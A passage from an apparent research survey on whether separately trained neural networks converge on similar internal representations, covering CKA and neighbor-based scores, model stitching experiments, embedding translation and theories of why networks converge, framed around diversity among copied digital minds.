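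Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only the distances between nearby inputs, and found no alignment after calibration. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighborhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, because matching the whole geometry implies matching neighborhoods, but not the reverse.

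### What happens with millions of images

In a set of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbor may not resemble it much. *Back into Plato's Cave* shows examples in which the two are unrelated because the set contains nothing closer. Two networks can then share nearest neighbors for lack of alternatives. In a larger set, the networks' nearest neighbors are closer matches and may differ. For a photograph of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbor might be another car in the same pose, while the language network's might be a caption that mentions the same model of car.

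The researchers therefore kept the original images as test cases but searched for neighbors in much larger collections. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.135 among 1,024 images and 0.008 among 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When another AI model wrote detailed captions of about 500 words for a million of the images, the overlap was higher throughout but still fell as the collection grew.

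To check whether a defect in the score caused this fall, the researchers ran the same test on pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. The overlap within these pairs fell by half at most, whereas the image–text overlap at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. The image–text overlap stayed steady when k grew with the collection so that k always covered the nearest 1% of images. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad groups such as cars and dogs, but arrange the members of each group differently.

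Another test in the same paper used photographs from many categories to measure how well a vision model and a language model agreed on the order of all the distances, from the most similar pair of photographs to the least. The correlation was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three directions along which each model's activations varied most, and 0.55 when they included every direction. Each model's ordering depended on the extra directions, so they were not noise, but the two models used them differently. CKA hardly changed, because the top three directions accounted for 80% of its weight.

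The trend toward greater alignment may also be weakening. The researchers tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than assuming they were all average. On the common-sense and text-prediction tests that Huh and colleagues had used, the trend partly continued. These comparisons held the vision model fixed, so they don't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

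### Relations and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with global scores that depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that these scores differ in two ways, so the global scores might have lost their trend either because they are global or because they use distances. Finding out which required a global score that ignores distances.

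They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. Network A's tree for the four photographs in the previous section links cat 1 to cat 2, cat 1 to cat 3, and cat 3 to the dog. In E, where cat 1 and cat 3 have swapped places, the tree links cat 3 to cat 2, cat 3 to cat 1, and cat 1 to the dog. Only the link between cats 1 and 3 appears in both trees, so the score is one third.

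All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would predict, even after calibration. The overlap generally rose with model size, much as mKNN did. The similarity in how the models grouped inputs therefore seemed to extend beyond local neighborhoods.

The researchers next required the distances to match as well. They weighted each shared neighbor or link from 0 to 1 by how closely its length matched in the two networks, and gradually made the requirement stricter. On the mildest setting, the scores kept about 85% of their original value. On the second, where a 10% difference in length removes about 60% of a link's weight, the neighbor score kept 39% and the tree score 35%. On the third, both kept about 6%.

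A stricter requirement lowers any score unless the distances match perfectly. The 6% comes from a setting at which a link loses most of its weight if its length differs by even 1%, so it does not indicate near-total disagreement. More importantly, the scores also rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter. Larger models were more alike in which items they represented as related, but the evidence that they were more alike in exact distances was much weaker.

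### The case for leaving global convergence open

By this point, the disagreement was partly about what "convergence" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can call the Platonic hypothesis true or false until its proponents specify which differences between representations they will ignore. If they ignore every difference that linear mixing can remove, the comparison has the same flaw as CCA on small tests. Networks with different widths and objectives will generally fail the comparison if it requires identical distances.

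Shi and colleagues addressed the same problem by ranking the tests by strictness. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on neighbors and spanning trees. Agreement on neighbors implies none of the other kinds of agreement. Huh and colleagues made a claim about the strictest level, but their main evidence came from near the bottom of the ranking. Shi and colleagues then reanalyzed the three critical studies.

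Their most striking result concerns null calibration. They measured whether CKA rose with language model size within four model families, using a rank correlation that is 1 if every larger model scores higher and −1 if every larger model scores lower.

| Language-model family | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
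| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration can reverse a trend because the threshold may rise faster than the score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.55 against a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the larger model looks less aligned. Shi and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level. This may not be the pair that produced the reported score, so a large model's calibrated score can fall because of a layer that played no part in its result. When they chose the layers in advance, either in the middle of the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction in all four families.

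This weakens Gröger and colleagues' case against global convergence but doesn't show that such convergence occurs. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would also keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers separately before picking the highest. The trend came out at −0.88 instead, so their explanation is incomplete. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, which is too few for a statistically significant trend.

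Data preparation also made a large difference. Huh and colleagues had trimmed extreme activations before computing their scores. With trimming, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This choice can therefore reverse even the trend in shared neighbors (mKNN), which Gröger and colleagues had found to survive calibration.

Shi and colleagues also object that the spanning-tree score mostly repeats what mKNN measures at k = 1. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and in network A every link is of this kind. In the image–text pairs they studied, such links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The remaining shared links, which do carry global information, were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish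 that they became more common as models grew.

Shi and colleagues disagree with the earlier work about larger image collections less than their framing suggests. They attribute the collapse in mKNN scores at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbors in a collection of millions are much closer than those among a thousand. *Back into Plato's Cave* also treats the test as more fine-grained in larger collections. Both papers found that scores stayed stable when k, the number of neighbors compared, grew with the collection.

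### Common ground and its bearing on copied minds

All the studies found that the broad groupings in image and text networks match far more than chance would predict, but none found a close match in the details. Researchers still dispute whether the networks' whole geometry becomes more alike as models improve.

That dispute is mostly about networks that learn from different kinds of data. Designers who wanted diversity among copied minds would probably vary the seed, the examples or the objective, and leave all the minds able to read and see. Networks that learn from the same kind of data agree in much finer detail. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested six language models from different families on descriptions of photographs within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Their measures of which descriptions were most alike matched almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Some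 of this agreement may come from similar wording in the descriptions, just as similar pixels can inflate the scores of vision models. Vision models from two different families scored about 0.82 for agreement on the order of distances across all categories.

Shi and colleagues measured how quickly neighbor overlap falls as the test set grows, which shows how far agreement between models extends into fine detail. Each doubling of the set lowered the overlap by about a third for image–text pairs, about 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for Pythia language models that differed only in their seed. The criticisms of the Platonic hypothesis therefore do little to weaken the first step of the argument for models whose training differs least. If future minds resemble these models, a new seed alone would probably add little diversity to how they represent familiar things.

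Training on different kinds of data appears to produce more diversity. A mind that had learned only from text and one that had learned only from images might agree that two photographs both show cars, yet differ in the fine distinctions an attacker would need in order to pass off one car as another. But neither could do all of the other's work, so this kind of diversity would reduce capability as well as cost money. These networks were all trained separately, so the results do not extend to forks.

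The trend toward greater similarity among more capable models is a weaker basis for prediction. If it is real, more advanced minds would be harder to diversify than today's networks. But it has leveled off on several tests and depends on how researchers prepare the data, so extending it to much more capable minds would be speculative.

Convergence would also be less dangerous if networks came to resemble each other because they were all approaching the truth, as Huh and colleagues propose. The networks would then mostly share accurate beliefs, and Huh and colleagues suggest that false statements might become rarer as models grow. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity scores cannot support this conclusion. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which an internal state that normally responds to dogs also responds to a horse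 in poor light. The state's correlation with dogs does not show whether it represents dogs or something broader that includes badly lit horses. Two networks with this state would score as closely aligned on clear photographs, and both would mistake the horse for a dog.

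## Swapping parts between separately trained networks

A similarity score can show that two networks arrange the same inputs similarly, but it doesn't provide a way to convert one network's activations into the other's, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out. Model stitching tests whether such a conversion works. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and check whether the hybrid can still perform the task.

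### How to stitch two networks

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut two trained networks in two, usually after the same layer. Keep the front half of the first and the back half of the second.
2. Put a small connecting layer between them.
3. Freeze the weights of both halves and train only the connecting layer, usually on the task that the networks already perform.
4. Measure the hybrid's error on new inputs, and subtract the error of the intact network that supplied the back half. The difference is the stitching penalty.

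If the intact network mislabels 5% of photographs and the hybrid mislabels 8%, the penalty is 3 percentage points.

Networks A and B need a connecting layer because their cat and dog units are in opposite order. Without one, B's back half outputs "dog" when it receives A's vector for the cat, (3, 1). A connecting layer that swaps the two numbers reduces the penalty to zero. An attacker could also use the swap to convert the edit that worked only on A into one that works on B. The converted edit subtracts 3 from B's second number, which changes (1, 3) to (1, 0) and B's output to "dog".

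The connecting layer has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to recognize a cat by itself. For image networks, researchers typically use a layer that computes the same weighted sums of units at every position in the picture. It can recombine features but can't compare one part of the picture with another.

### The first results

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the technique in their 2015 paper *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognize places could replace those of AlexNet, which had learned to recognize objects.

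Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied stitching much more widely. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, using several convolutional architectures and a vision transformer, and stitched each pair at a series of depths. Stitching lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. The result was similar when the two networks had learned from entirely separate sets of photographs. As a control, they used an untrained network as the front half. The accuracy loss was then large, especially when the networks were joined at a late layer, so the connecting layer was not doing the recognition itself.

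They then stitched ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives. One was trained to classify ImageNet photographs using human labels. The others learned their features without labels, through the self-supervised methods SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and only a simple classifier added at the end was trained with labels. The early layers of these networks worked with the later layers of the labeled network at every depth, with a penalty of at most about 5 points. In a smaller version on CIFAR-10, the penalty was at most 3 points, even though CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. A designer who looked only at the lower CKA scores might have concluded that changing the objective had produced quite different representations.

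Stitching can disagree with CKA in this way because stitching ignores whatever the back half doesn't need. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 units with random activations to a layer, which lowers CKA even though the connecting layer can discard them. Stitching can also show whether one network's front half is better or worse than another's, while similarity scores such as CKA show only how much they differ. A front half trained on 25,000 photographs improved a network trained on 10,000, whereas one trained on 5,000 made it worse.

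Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently reached much the same conclusion. Their worst hybrid, cut after the first layer, still had 80% of the intact network's accuracy. They also compared two ways of setting the connecting layer: task training, which adjusts it so that the hybrid gives right answers, and direct matching, which makes its output as close as possible to the second network's own activations for the same picture. Direct matching often worked fairly well, but at several layers accuracy collapsed where task training succeeded. Some hybrids must therefore have succeeded using activations that the second network would not have produced.

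### Stitches that succeed when they should fail

Bansal and colleagues joined only corresponding layers, such as the fifth layer of one network to the sixth of another. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining each layer of the first network to each layer of the second. A late layer of one network could feed an early layer of another, and the hybrid was still about 90% accurate even when the two layers were far apart. The researchers had expected a layer to fit only one or two nearby counterparts.

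One fairly harmless explanation is that a late layer still contains the information needed to name the object, so the connecting layer only has to pass that on. Hernandez and colleagues leaned toward another explanation, which they called hacking. The connecting layer might find unnatural activations that happen to make the back half give the right answer. They tested this by measuring how far the connecting layer's output was from the activations the back half normally receives. The gap was usually larger than with direct matching, but not by enough to settle the question. They also stressed that their findings did not contradict those of Bansal and colleagues, since corresponding layers did fit together.

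Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence of hacking. They stitched networks to themselves, so each layer's best match should have been itself. This was always the case with direct matching, but with task training it was true only 64% of the time in convolutional networks and 24% in small vision transformers. They then trained detectors to tell a layer's natural activations from unnatural ones. In most cases the detectors could distinguish a task-trained connecting layer's output from natural activations, often perfectly, even though the hybrid's accuracy remained excellent. Some connecting layers that initially passed activations on unchanged began producing unnatural ones during training. A task-trained connecting layer may therefore be unreliable for an attacker who wants to convert edits from one network to another.

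Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) report the most damaging experiments in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network on squares of plain color, with ten colors as the classes, and another on gray handwritten digits. They then joined the front of the color network to the back of the digit network and trained the connecting layer on the colored squares. The hybrid classified the squares with 100% accuracy, although they contained no digits. The digit network was 99% accurate on its own task.

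Smith and colleagues then replaced the front network with clusters of random numbers, one for each class, which they fed through a connecting layer into a network trained on ImageNet. The hybrid was 100% accurate when the connection was made at the later layers. In another test, they joined a network trained on photographs to one trained to recognize birds from spectrograms of their songs. When they made the join just before the final classifier, the hybrid scored 88%, ten points higher than the birdsong network had scored on birdsong.

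All of these representations formed well-separated clusters. The connecting layer only had to pair each cluster with one that the back half could recognize, such as "red" with "zero", and any pairing would work. When the researchers made the clusters of random numbers less distinct, accuracy fell. An attacker who repainted the background would fool the color network but not the digit network, so two networks can be stitched together perfectly and still have quite different weaknesses.

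Not everything can be stitched. The random clusters scored below 5% at the two earliest positions in the ImageNet network, though Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped. Clustering readily explains successful stitches at the last layers of a ten-way classifier, but it is a less convincing explanation at early layers, at least on a task with as many categories as ImageNet.

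### Narrower claims and stricter tests

One reply is to accept the experiments and claim less. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if a stitch is perfect, the first representation contains all the information in the second that is useful for the task, in a form the connecting layer can extract. Two representations are equivalent for the task only if stitching works in both directions. By this definition, a color network and a digit network are equivalent on data where color and digit always go together, because either one reveals the class, even though their representations differ.

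Almudévar and Ortega tested their theory on 58 vision networks and more than 12,000 pairs of layers. When one layer could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, stitching almost always worked, but it also often worked when reconstruction was poor. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) supports the first result with a mathematical limit on a stitched network's error, which depends on how well the two representations align. Task difficulty also matters. With rare exceptions, networks trained to distinguish 100 kinds of object were at least as easy to stitch when they only had to sort the objects into 20 broader groups. Successful stitching on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that two networks would agree on a harder one.

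Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, tried to fix the stitching test itself. They adjust pixels much as Jones and colleagues did to correct CKA, but they start from random noise and continue until the first network represents the result almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They train the connecting layer on these synthetic pictures to reproduce the second network's responses to them, then test the hybrid on ordinary photographs. If both networks respond to the same features, both will represent a synthetic picture of a cat as a cat. If the second network represents it as noise, the connecting layer learns the wrong correspondences and the hybrid fails.

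They applied this to four front halves, all joined to the same back half trained on CIFAR-10:

- the same network's own front half
- one from a network with a different seed
- one from a network trained mostly without labels
- one from a network that had learned to classify pictures by a single colored pixel added to each

Under ordinary stitching, all four networks looked highly similar to the original at the deep layers. Under the new test, similarity fell more sharply with each step down the list, and the network that relied on the colored pixel dropped to chance. The new test also showed that networks from different seeds share less than ordinary stitching suggests.

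That matters for copied minds because a network like C, which matches A only on ordinary photographs, would pass an ordinary stitching test with no penalty, but the synthetic pictures could reveal the difference. The results also supported Jones and colleagues' finding that hardened networks resemble each other more, which suggests that hardening each mind could make the minds somewhat less diverse. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a perfect measure of similarity to check theirs against, and they tested only image classifiers.

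Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, make a more practical case for stitching. They joined large vision models that differ in both data and objective, including DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text. Training the connecting layer only on the task worked poorly when the cut came early. With DINOv2 in front and a cut after the second of 24 layers, the hybrid labeled only 25% of satellite images correctly. Training the connecting layer first to reproduce the second model's final activations for each image, and then on the task, raised accuracy to 52%.

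To test whether the extra layer explained the results, the researchers inserted an identical one into each intact model and trained it the same way. With a cut after layer 22, these controls scored 69.9% and 68.9%, and the two hybrids scored 71.8% and 72.2%.

The first training stage uses no labels, so the connecting layer can't succeed just by pairing clusters with classes. The layer also worked nearly as well when the researchers trained it on a general collection of 1.1 million images. These models therefore seem to share more than a tendency to form clusters. But the usual connecting layer here was a small nonlinear network, which can compensate for larger differences between models than the simple layers in earlier work. The hybrids also outperformed both controls, which Mai and colleagues attribute to the models' complementary strengths. Models can therefore be compatible enough to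 exchange parts and still detect different features.

### Translation without a trained connecting layer

Training a connecting layer gives it a chance to cheat. Luca Moschella and colleagues avoided this in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022). They choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors:

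cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the anchors are the cat and dog photographs from the first example, and a third photograph gives (2, 1) in network A. Its similarity to the cat, (3, 1), is 0.99, and its similarity to the dog, (1, 3), is 0.71. Network D, whose representation is a rotated and enlarged version of A's, gives (3, −1) for the new photograph, (4, −2) for the cat and (4, 2) for the dog. The similarities are again 0.99 and 0.71, so the photograph has the relative representation (0.99, 0.71) in both networks, even though their activations differ. A back half trained on relative representations from A can therefore use those from D without further training.

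This works only to the extent that the angles match, so success is fairly direct evidence of shared geometry. The method needs some matched data, because both networks have to process the same anchors. The back half also has to be trained on relative representations.

Moschella and colleagues also stitched together autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, and judged the results by the output pictures. Plausible pictures can mislead too. When Smith and colleagues used a trained layer to connect an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, the combined network took in pictures of clothing and produced pictures that looked like digits.

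Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) by translating between models without any matched examples. They worked with text embeddings, which represent a whole passage as one vector. Their method, vec2vec, takes vectors that each model computed from different texts and learns to convert both kinds into a common form and back. During training, a second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator improves until the second network can't tell them apart. The translator also has to preserve the distances between passages and recover the original vector when a translation is reversed.

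For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own vectors for the same texts. In some tests, every translated vector was closer to its correct counterpart than to any of about 8,000 others. An arbitrary pairing of clusters, like the one in the color experiment, could not produce such accurate matches. Without matched examples, the method can find the right correspondence only if the two collections of vectors have a similar overall shape.

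The result creates a security risk, because someone who steals a database of embeddings can translate them and infer what the original documents were about without access to the model that made them. It is less informative about copied minds, mainly because embedding models are built to place texts with similar meanings close together, which makes them more likely to agree than the inner layers of systems trained for different kinds of work. The translation is also imperfect. A cosine of 0.92 still leaves an angle of about 23 degrees between the translated vector and the true one, and other pairs of models did worse. The method also needs many vectors from both models, and its adversarial training can be unstable.

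### Shared representations and different answers

Even when two networks represent an input in the same way, they may do different things with it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, using 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier, called a probe, could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point, as they processed the questions, and 0.274 after it, as they produced their answers.

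Much of the early similarity may not come from learning. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The untrained models also shared more nearest neighbors, 59% against 44%, and chance alone would give less than 1%. They evidently had real structure in common, not just a high CKA from an inflated chance level, and that structure must have come from the questions and the architecture. Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and training makes them diverge.

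The baseline is a good reason to distrust a high raw CKA between language models, but it doesn't show that trained models have learned nothing in common. Training could have removed one kind of similarity and added another. Swapping parts can distinguish these two kinds of similarity. In the image experiments, an untrained half generally failed when joined to a trained one, while two trained halves worked together. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test on these language models.

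Usama and Chang next asked whether the shared information affects the models' answers. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right about another 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the models shared only a little of this information. When the researchers deleted the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, but this figure comes from just the five questions that all 14 models in the main group had solved. On a larger set of questions, which at least ten of the 14 had solved, 5.5% changed.

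They describe the shared information as having minimal causal influence. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they deleted only the directions that predict whether an answer will be right. Those directions could be a by-product of the model's work, much as a student's hesitation predicts a wrong answer without causing it. Everything else the models shared stayed in place, including whatever represented the content of the question.

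The comparison of right and wrong answers is more useful for judging whether models share weaknesses. Two models' representations were less alike on questions where they gave the same answer (average CKA 0.906) than on questions where their answers differed (0.951), the opposite of what we would expect if similar representations led to the same mistakes. Models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse. High similarity in the middle layers was therefore a poor guide to whether two models would give the same answer. If future minds resemble these models, some diversity could survive in the later stages of processing even where the earlier stages converge. An attack that corrupted the early stages might still defeat them all, because every later stage depends on the output of the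 early ones.

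## Which differences in training make representations differ

Changing only the random seed leaves networks much alike, so a designer who wants diverse minds has to vary something else. What to vary depends on why separately trained networks converge.

### Proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes, which could act together:

- Tasks: every task and every training example rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a network that has to do many things well.
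- Capacity: if a best representation exists, large networks are more likely to be able to express it, whereas small ones may miss it in different ways.
- Simplicity: a large network could fit the same data in many ways, but training favors simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this preference to grow stronger with size.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If shared tasks cause convergence, designers should give the minds different tasks. If capacity causes convergence, they could avoid it only by building smaller and presumably weaker minds. If minds converge because training favors simple fits, designers could look for training methods that favor other kinds of fits.

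The task argument resembles an earlier one in the philosophy of neuroscience. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, tried to explain why networks trained to recognize objects come to resemble the brain areas that do the same job. Their answer, the contravariance principle, is that a network of a given size has fewer ways to solve a harder task, so any two solutions are more likely to be similar.

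Even if there are few solutions, they may not be similar. The equation x² = 100 has only two solutions, 10 and −10, and they are much farther apart than any two of the infinitely many numbers between 9 and 11. Showing that the solutions are similar takes a further argument, which theorists have so far supplied only under strict conditions.

### What a hard task can force

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) assumes that every input reflects a few hidden quantities, such as an animal's weight and height. A network receives noisy, scrambled measurements of these quantities and has to answer several yes-or-no questions about them. An optimal network gives the correct probability for each answer.

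Those probabilities reveal the best estimates of the animal's measurements. Suppose one question is whether the animal weighs more than 5 kg, and the measurements give its weight with a standard error of 1 kg. If the right probability of "yes" is 84%, the best estimate must be 6 kg, because the true value has an 84% chance of lying above a boundary one standard error below the estimate. The right probability for a question about height likewise reveals the best estimate of height. The network can't answer both questions optimally unless its activations contain both estimates.

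The theorem requires at least as many independent questions as hidden quantities. It also requires some noise, because without it every probability is 0 or 1, whatever the distance from the boundary. Under these conditions, and with a standard output function, a weighted sum of the activations approximately recovers each estimate. If there are many more questions than quantities, the quantities also lie along perpendicular directions. Vafidis and colleagues found the predicted representations in small recurrent networks and in transformers.

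The proof implies that two networks could learn to answer entirely different questions and still represent the same quantities in linearly related ways. Changing the tasks would then add little diversity as long as all of them depended on the same underlying facts. But the proof covers a small world with simple boundaries, and it doesn't rule out other differences between the networks.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize a version of the contravariance principle for individual units. In the earlier example, network D's two units carried the sum of network A's activations and the dog activation minus the cat activation. Suppose D replaces negative totals with zero, as most networks do. Two photographs that A represents as (3, 1) and (4, 0) both become (4, 0) in D, and no weighted sum of D's activations can separate them. Two networks can therefore be linear mixtures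 of each other both before and after such a step only if the units that matter to the task correspond.

Their first theorem puts a minimum on the share of units in a layer that must have a counterpart in the other network:

share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of those units that need a cut-off at zero for the network to do the task. If the task needs the cut-off in 90 of a layer's 100 units, at least 90% of the units have a counterpart in the other network. This theorem assumes that the networks already match up to linear mixing in two neighboring layers. A second theorem shows that, for networks with no unnecessary parts, a linear match in the final layer implies a linear match in every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks on hard tasks is "probably inevitable".

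The theorem's weak point is its assumption that networks have no spare units, because most real networks have many. Raghu and colleagues got nearly full accuracy from 25 directions in a layer of 512 units. Directions are not the same as units, but if a task needed only 25 of the 512 units, the theorem would guarantee counterparts for only about 5% of the layer. The theorem also doesn't explain why individual units did not correspond at all in the vision transformers that Kapoor and colleagues tested.

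A third line of theory infers similar representations from identical outputs. For a broad class of models, if two models assign exactly the same probabilities to the data, their representations must be linear transformations of each other, provided the data are varied enough. *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* objects that real models rarely assign exactly the same probabilities. Nearly equal probabilities are not enough, because Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can both come very close to the best possible fit and still have dissimilar representations. Good performance alone therefore doesn't guarantee that representations converge, though wider networks did end up with more similar ones in the same paper's experiments with artificial data.

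### Experiments that set the overlap

The theorems leave open how much tasks matter in ordinary training. In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), Vu, Li and colleagues tested this and a simpler explanation, that networks resemble each other because they learn from the same data. They varied how much the networks' training data or tasks overlapped, then measured how similar the representations were. The networks ranged from small classifiers to large language models and included diffusion models, which generate images.

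The effects of data and task are hard to separate because a new task usually comes with new examples. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, separates them using ColorShapeDigit800K, a dataset in which the images stay the same and only the labels change. For example, one network could learn to name the color in a picture while another learns to name the digit. Any difference between two such networks beyond the usual effect of the seed must come from the task.

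Similarity rose with both kinds of overlap, and in the earlier version combining them had the strongest effect. The evidence was clear for classifiers of images and text but weaker for language models that generate text. One possible reason is that predicting the next word amounts to a huge number of tasks, as Huh and colleagues point out, so two text generators share most of their tasks even when their training texts differ. If so, digital minds may be less diverse, because many of them may resemble text generators more than classifiers. Vu and colleagues also found that attacks transfer more easily between similar vision models.

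How often something appears in the training data can also affect how similarly models represent it. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) treat a representation as a mixture of a signal that all models share, a bias from each model's architecture and training, and noise from having too few examples. If they are right, models should agree more about common things than about rare ones. They tested this on English words, and language models and text-embedding models did agree more about the more frequent words. The results suggested that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is four times as common has about half the noise.

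This suggests another explanation, that capable models may look alike because they learned from more data and so have less noise, even if there are many good solutions. It also suggests that giving each mind less data would be an easy way to make minds differ. The drawback is that they would disagree mostly because each had learned some things badly, and attackers look for a mind's errors about rare things.

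### Capacity and simplicity under test

The capacity argument fits the finding by Morcos and colleagues that wider networks resemble each other more. But *Dogs aren't Cars* reports the opposite in a set of vision models, where those with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA scores. The paper attributes this to small networks having no room for peculiarities, so that they rely on the broad categories any competent classifier needs. The choice of score probably explains part of the conflict, since CKA mostly reflects broad categories. When the test used only dog breeds, those categories no longer hid the differences between the networks.

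The argument also assumes that the networks are all approaching the same optimum. Huh and colleagues accept that different objectives may have different optima, and they expect larger networks to converge only to the extent that those optima are close together. Experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

The simplicity argument works only if whatever is simple for one network is also simple for another. That is plausible for two networks with the same architecture, but less so for very different ones. Convergence caused by simplicity would also be dangerous, because the simplest fit is sometimes a shortcut. In the experiment by Athanasiadis and colleagues, one network learned to classify pictures by a single colored pixel. If training favors simple fits, a million minds trained on data with such a pixel might all learn to rely on it, whatever their seeds, and an attacker could then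 fool them all by changing it.

### What survives from the starting weights

Some differences between two networks may be unrelated to data or tasks. Shi and colleagues studied which kinds of similarity reliably appear when someone trains the same network again. They proved a result for linear autoencoders, which use only weighted sums to turn each input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it.

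Suppose one training run gives a cat the code (3, 1), a dog (1, 3) and an empty room (1, 1). The room is then a distance of 2 from each animal. A second run might double the first number in every code and halve the weights applied to it. The codes become (6, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 1), so the room is 4 from the cat but still 2 from the dog. Both runs produce identical reconstructions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other.

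The starting weights settle the matter instead. In an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, the imbalance between the weights that compress and the weights that reconstruct never changes. If λ is the imbalance along some direction at the start, then training ends with

s − 1/s = λ

where s is the square of the factor by which the code stretches that direction. With no imbalance, s is 1 and nothing stretches. An imbalance of 3.75 gives s = 4, which doubles the distances along that direction, as in the example. Two runs with random starting weights will almost certainly differ in their imbalances, and therefore in their distances, however much data they get.

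Designers can remove this difference with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Among solutions that reconstruct the data equally well, the penalty favors the same geometry in every run. Making the network compress and reconstruct with the same weights also has this effect. In Shi and colleagues' tests without weight decay or shared weights, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on distances, CKA or nearest neighbors within the set tolerances, at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

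The predictions held only partly for image networks. Shi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images, with a final stage that had the same freedom to stretch. Weight decay worked as predicted, and with 250,000 training images, distances and neighbors matched in all 96 pairs of networks. They had also predicted that neighbors would not match reliably without weight decay, but with the same number of images, neighbors matched in all 96 pairs trained without it. Very small starting weights worked as well as weight decay in the autoencoder, but not in these image networks under a standard training method.

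Leaving out weight decay could preserve differences between minds, but differences of this kind wouldn't protect against altered inputs. The two autoencoders in the example produce the same output for every input, so an altered photograph that fools one also fools the other. Only an attacker who edits internal activations would have to adjust for the stretching. A low similarity score can therefore overstate how much two networks' weaknesses differ.

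### Different objectives, different distances

Shi and colleagues proved another result about networks that learn with different objectives, in this case InfoNCE, which is common in practice, and the spectral contrastive loss. Both objectives are contrastive. They train a network to give similar representations to inputs that belong together, such as two views of one picture, and dissimilar representations to unrelated inputs, but they score the pairs of inputs with different formulas.

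In a simplified world with a fixed list of inputs, both objectives lead to the same ranking of distances. They disagree only about the distances themselves. If D is the squared distance between two inputs under InfoNCE, then with enough data the squared distance under the spectral loss is

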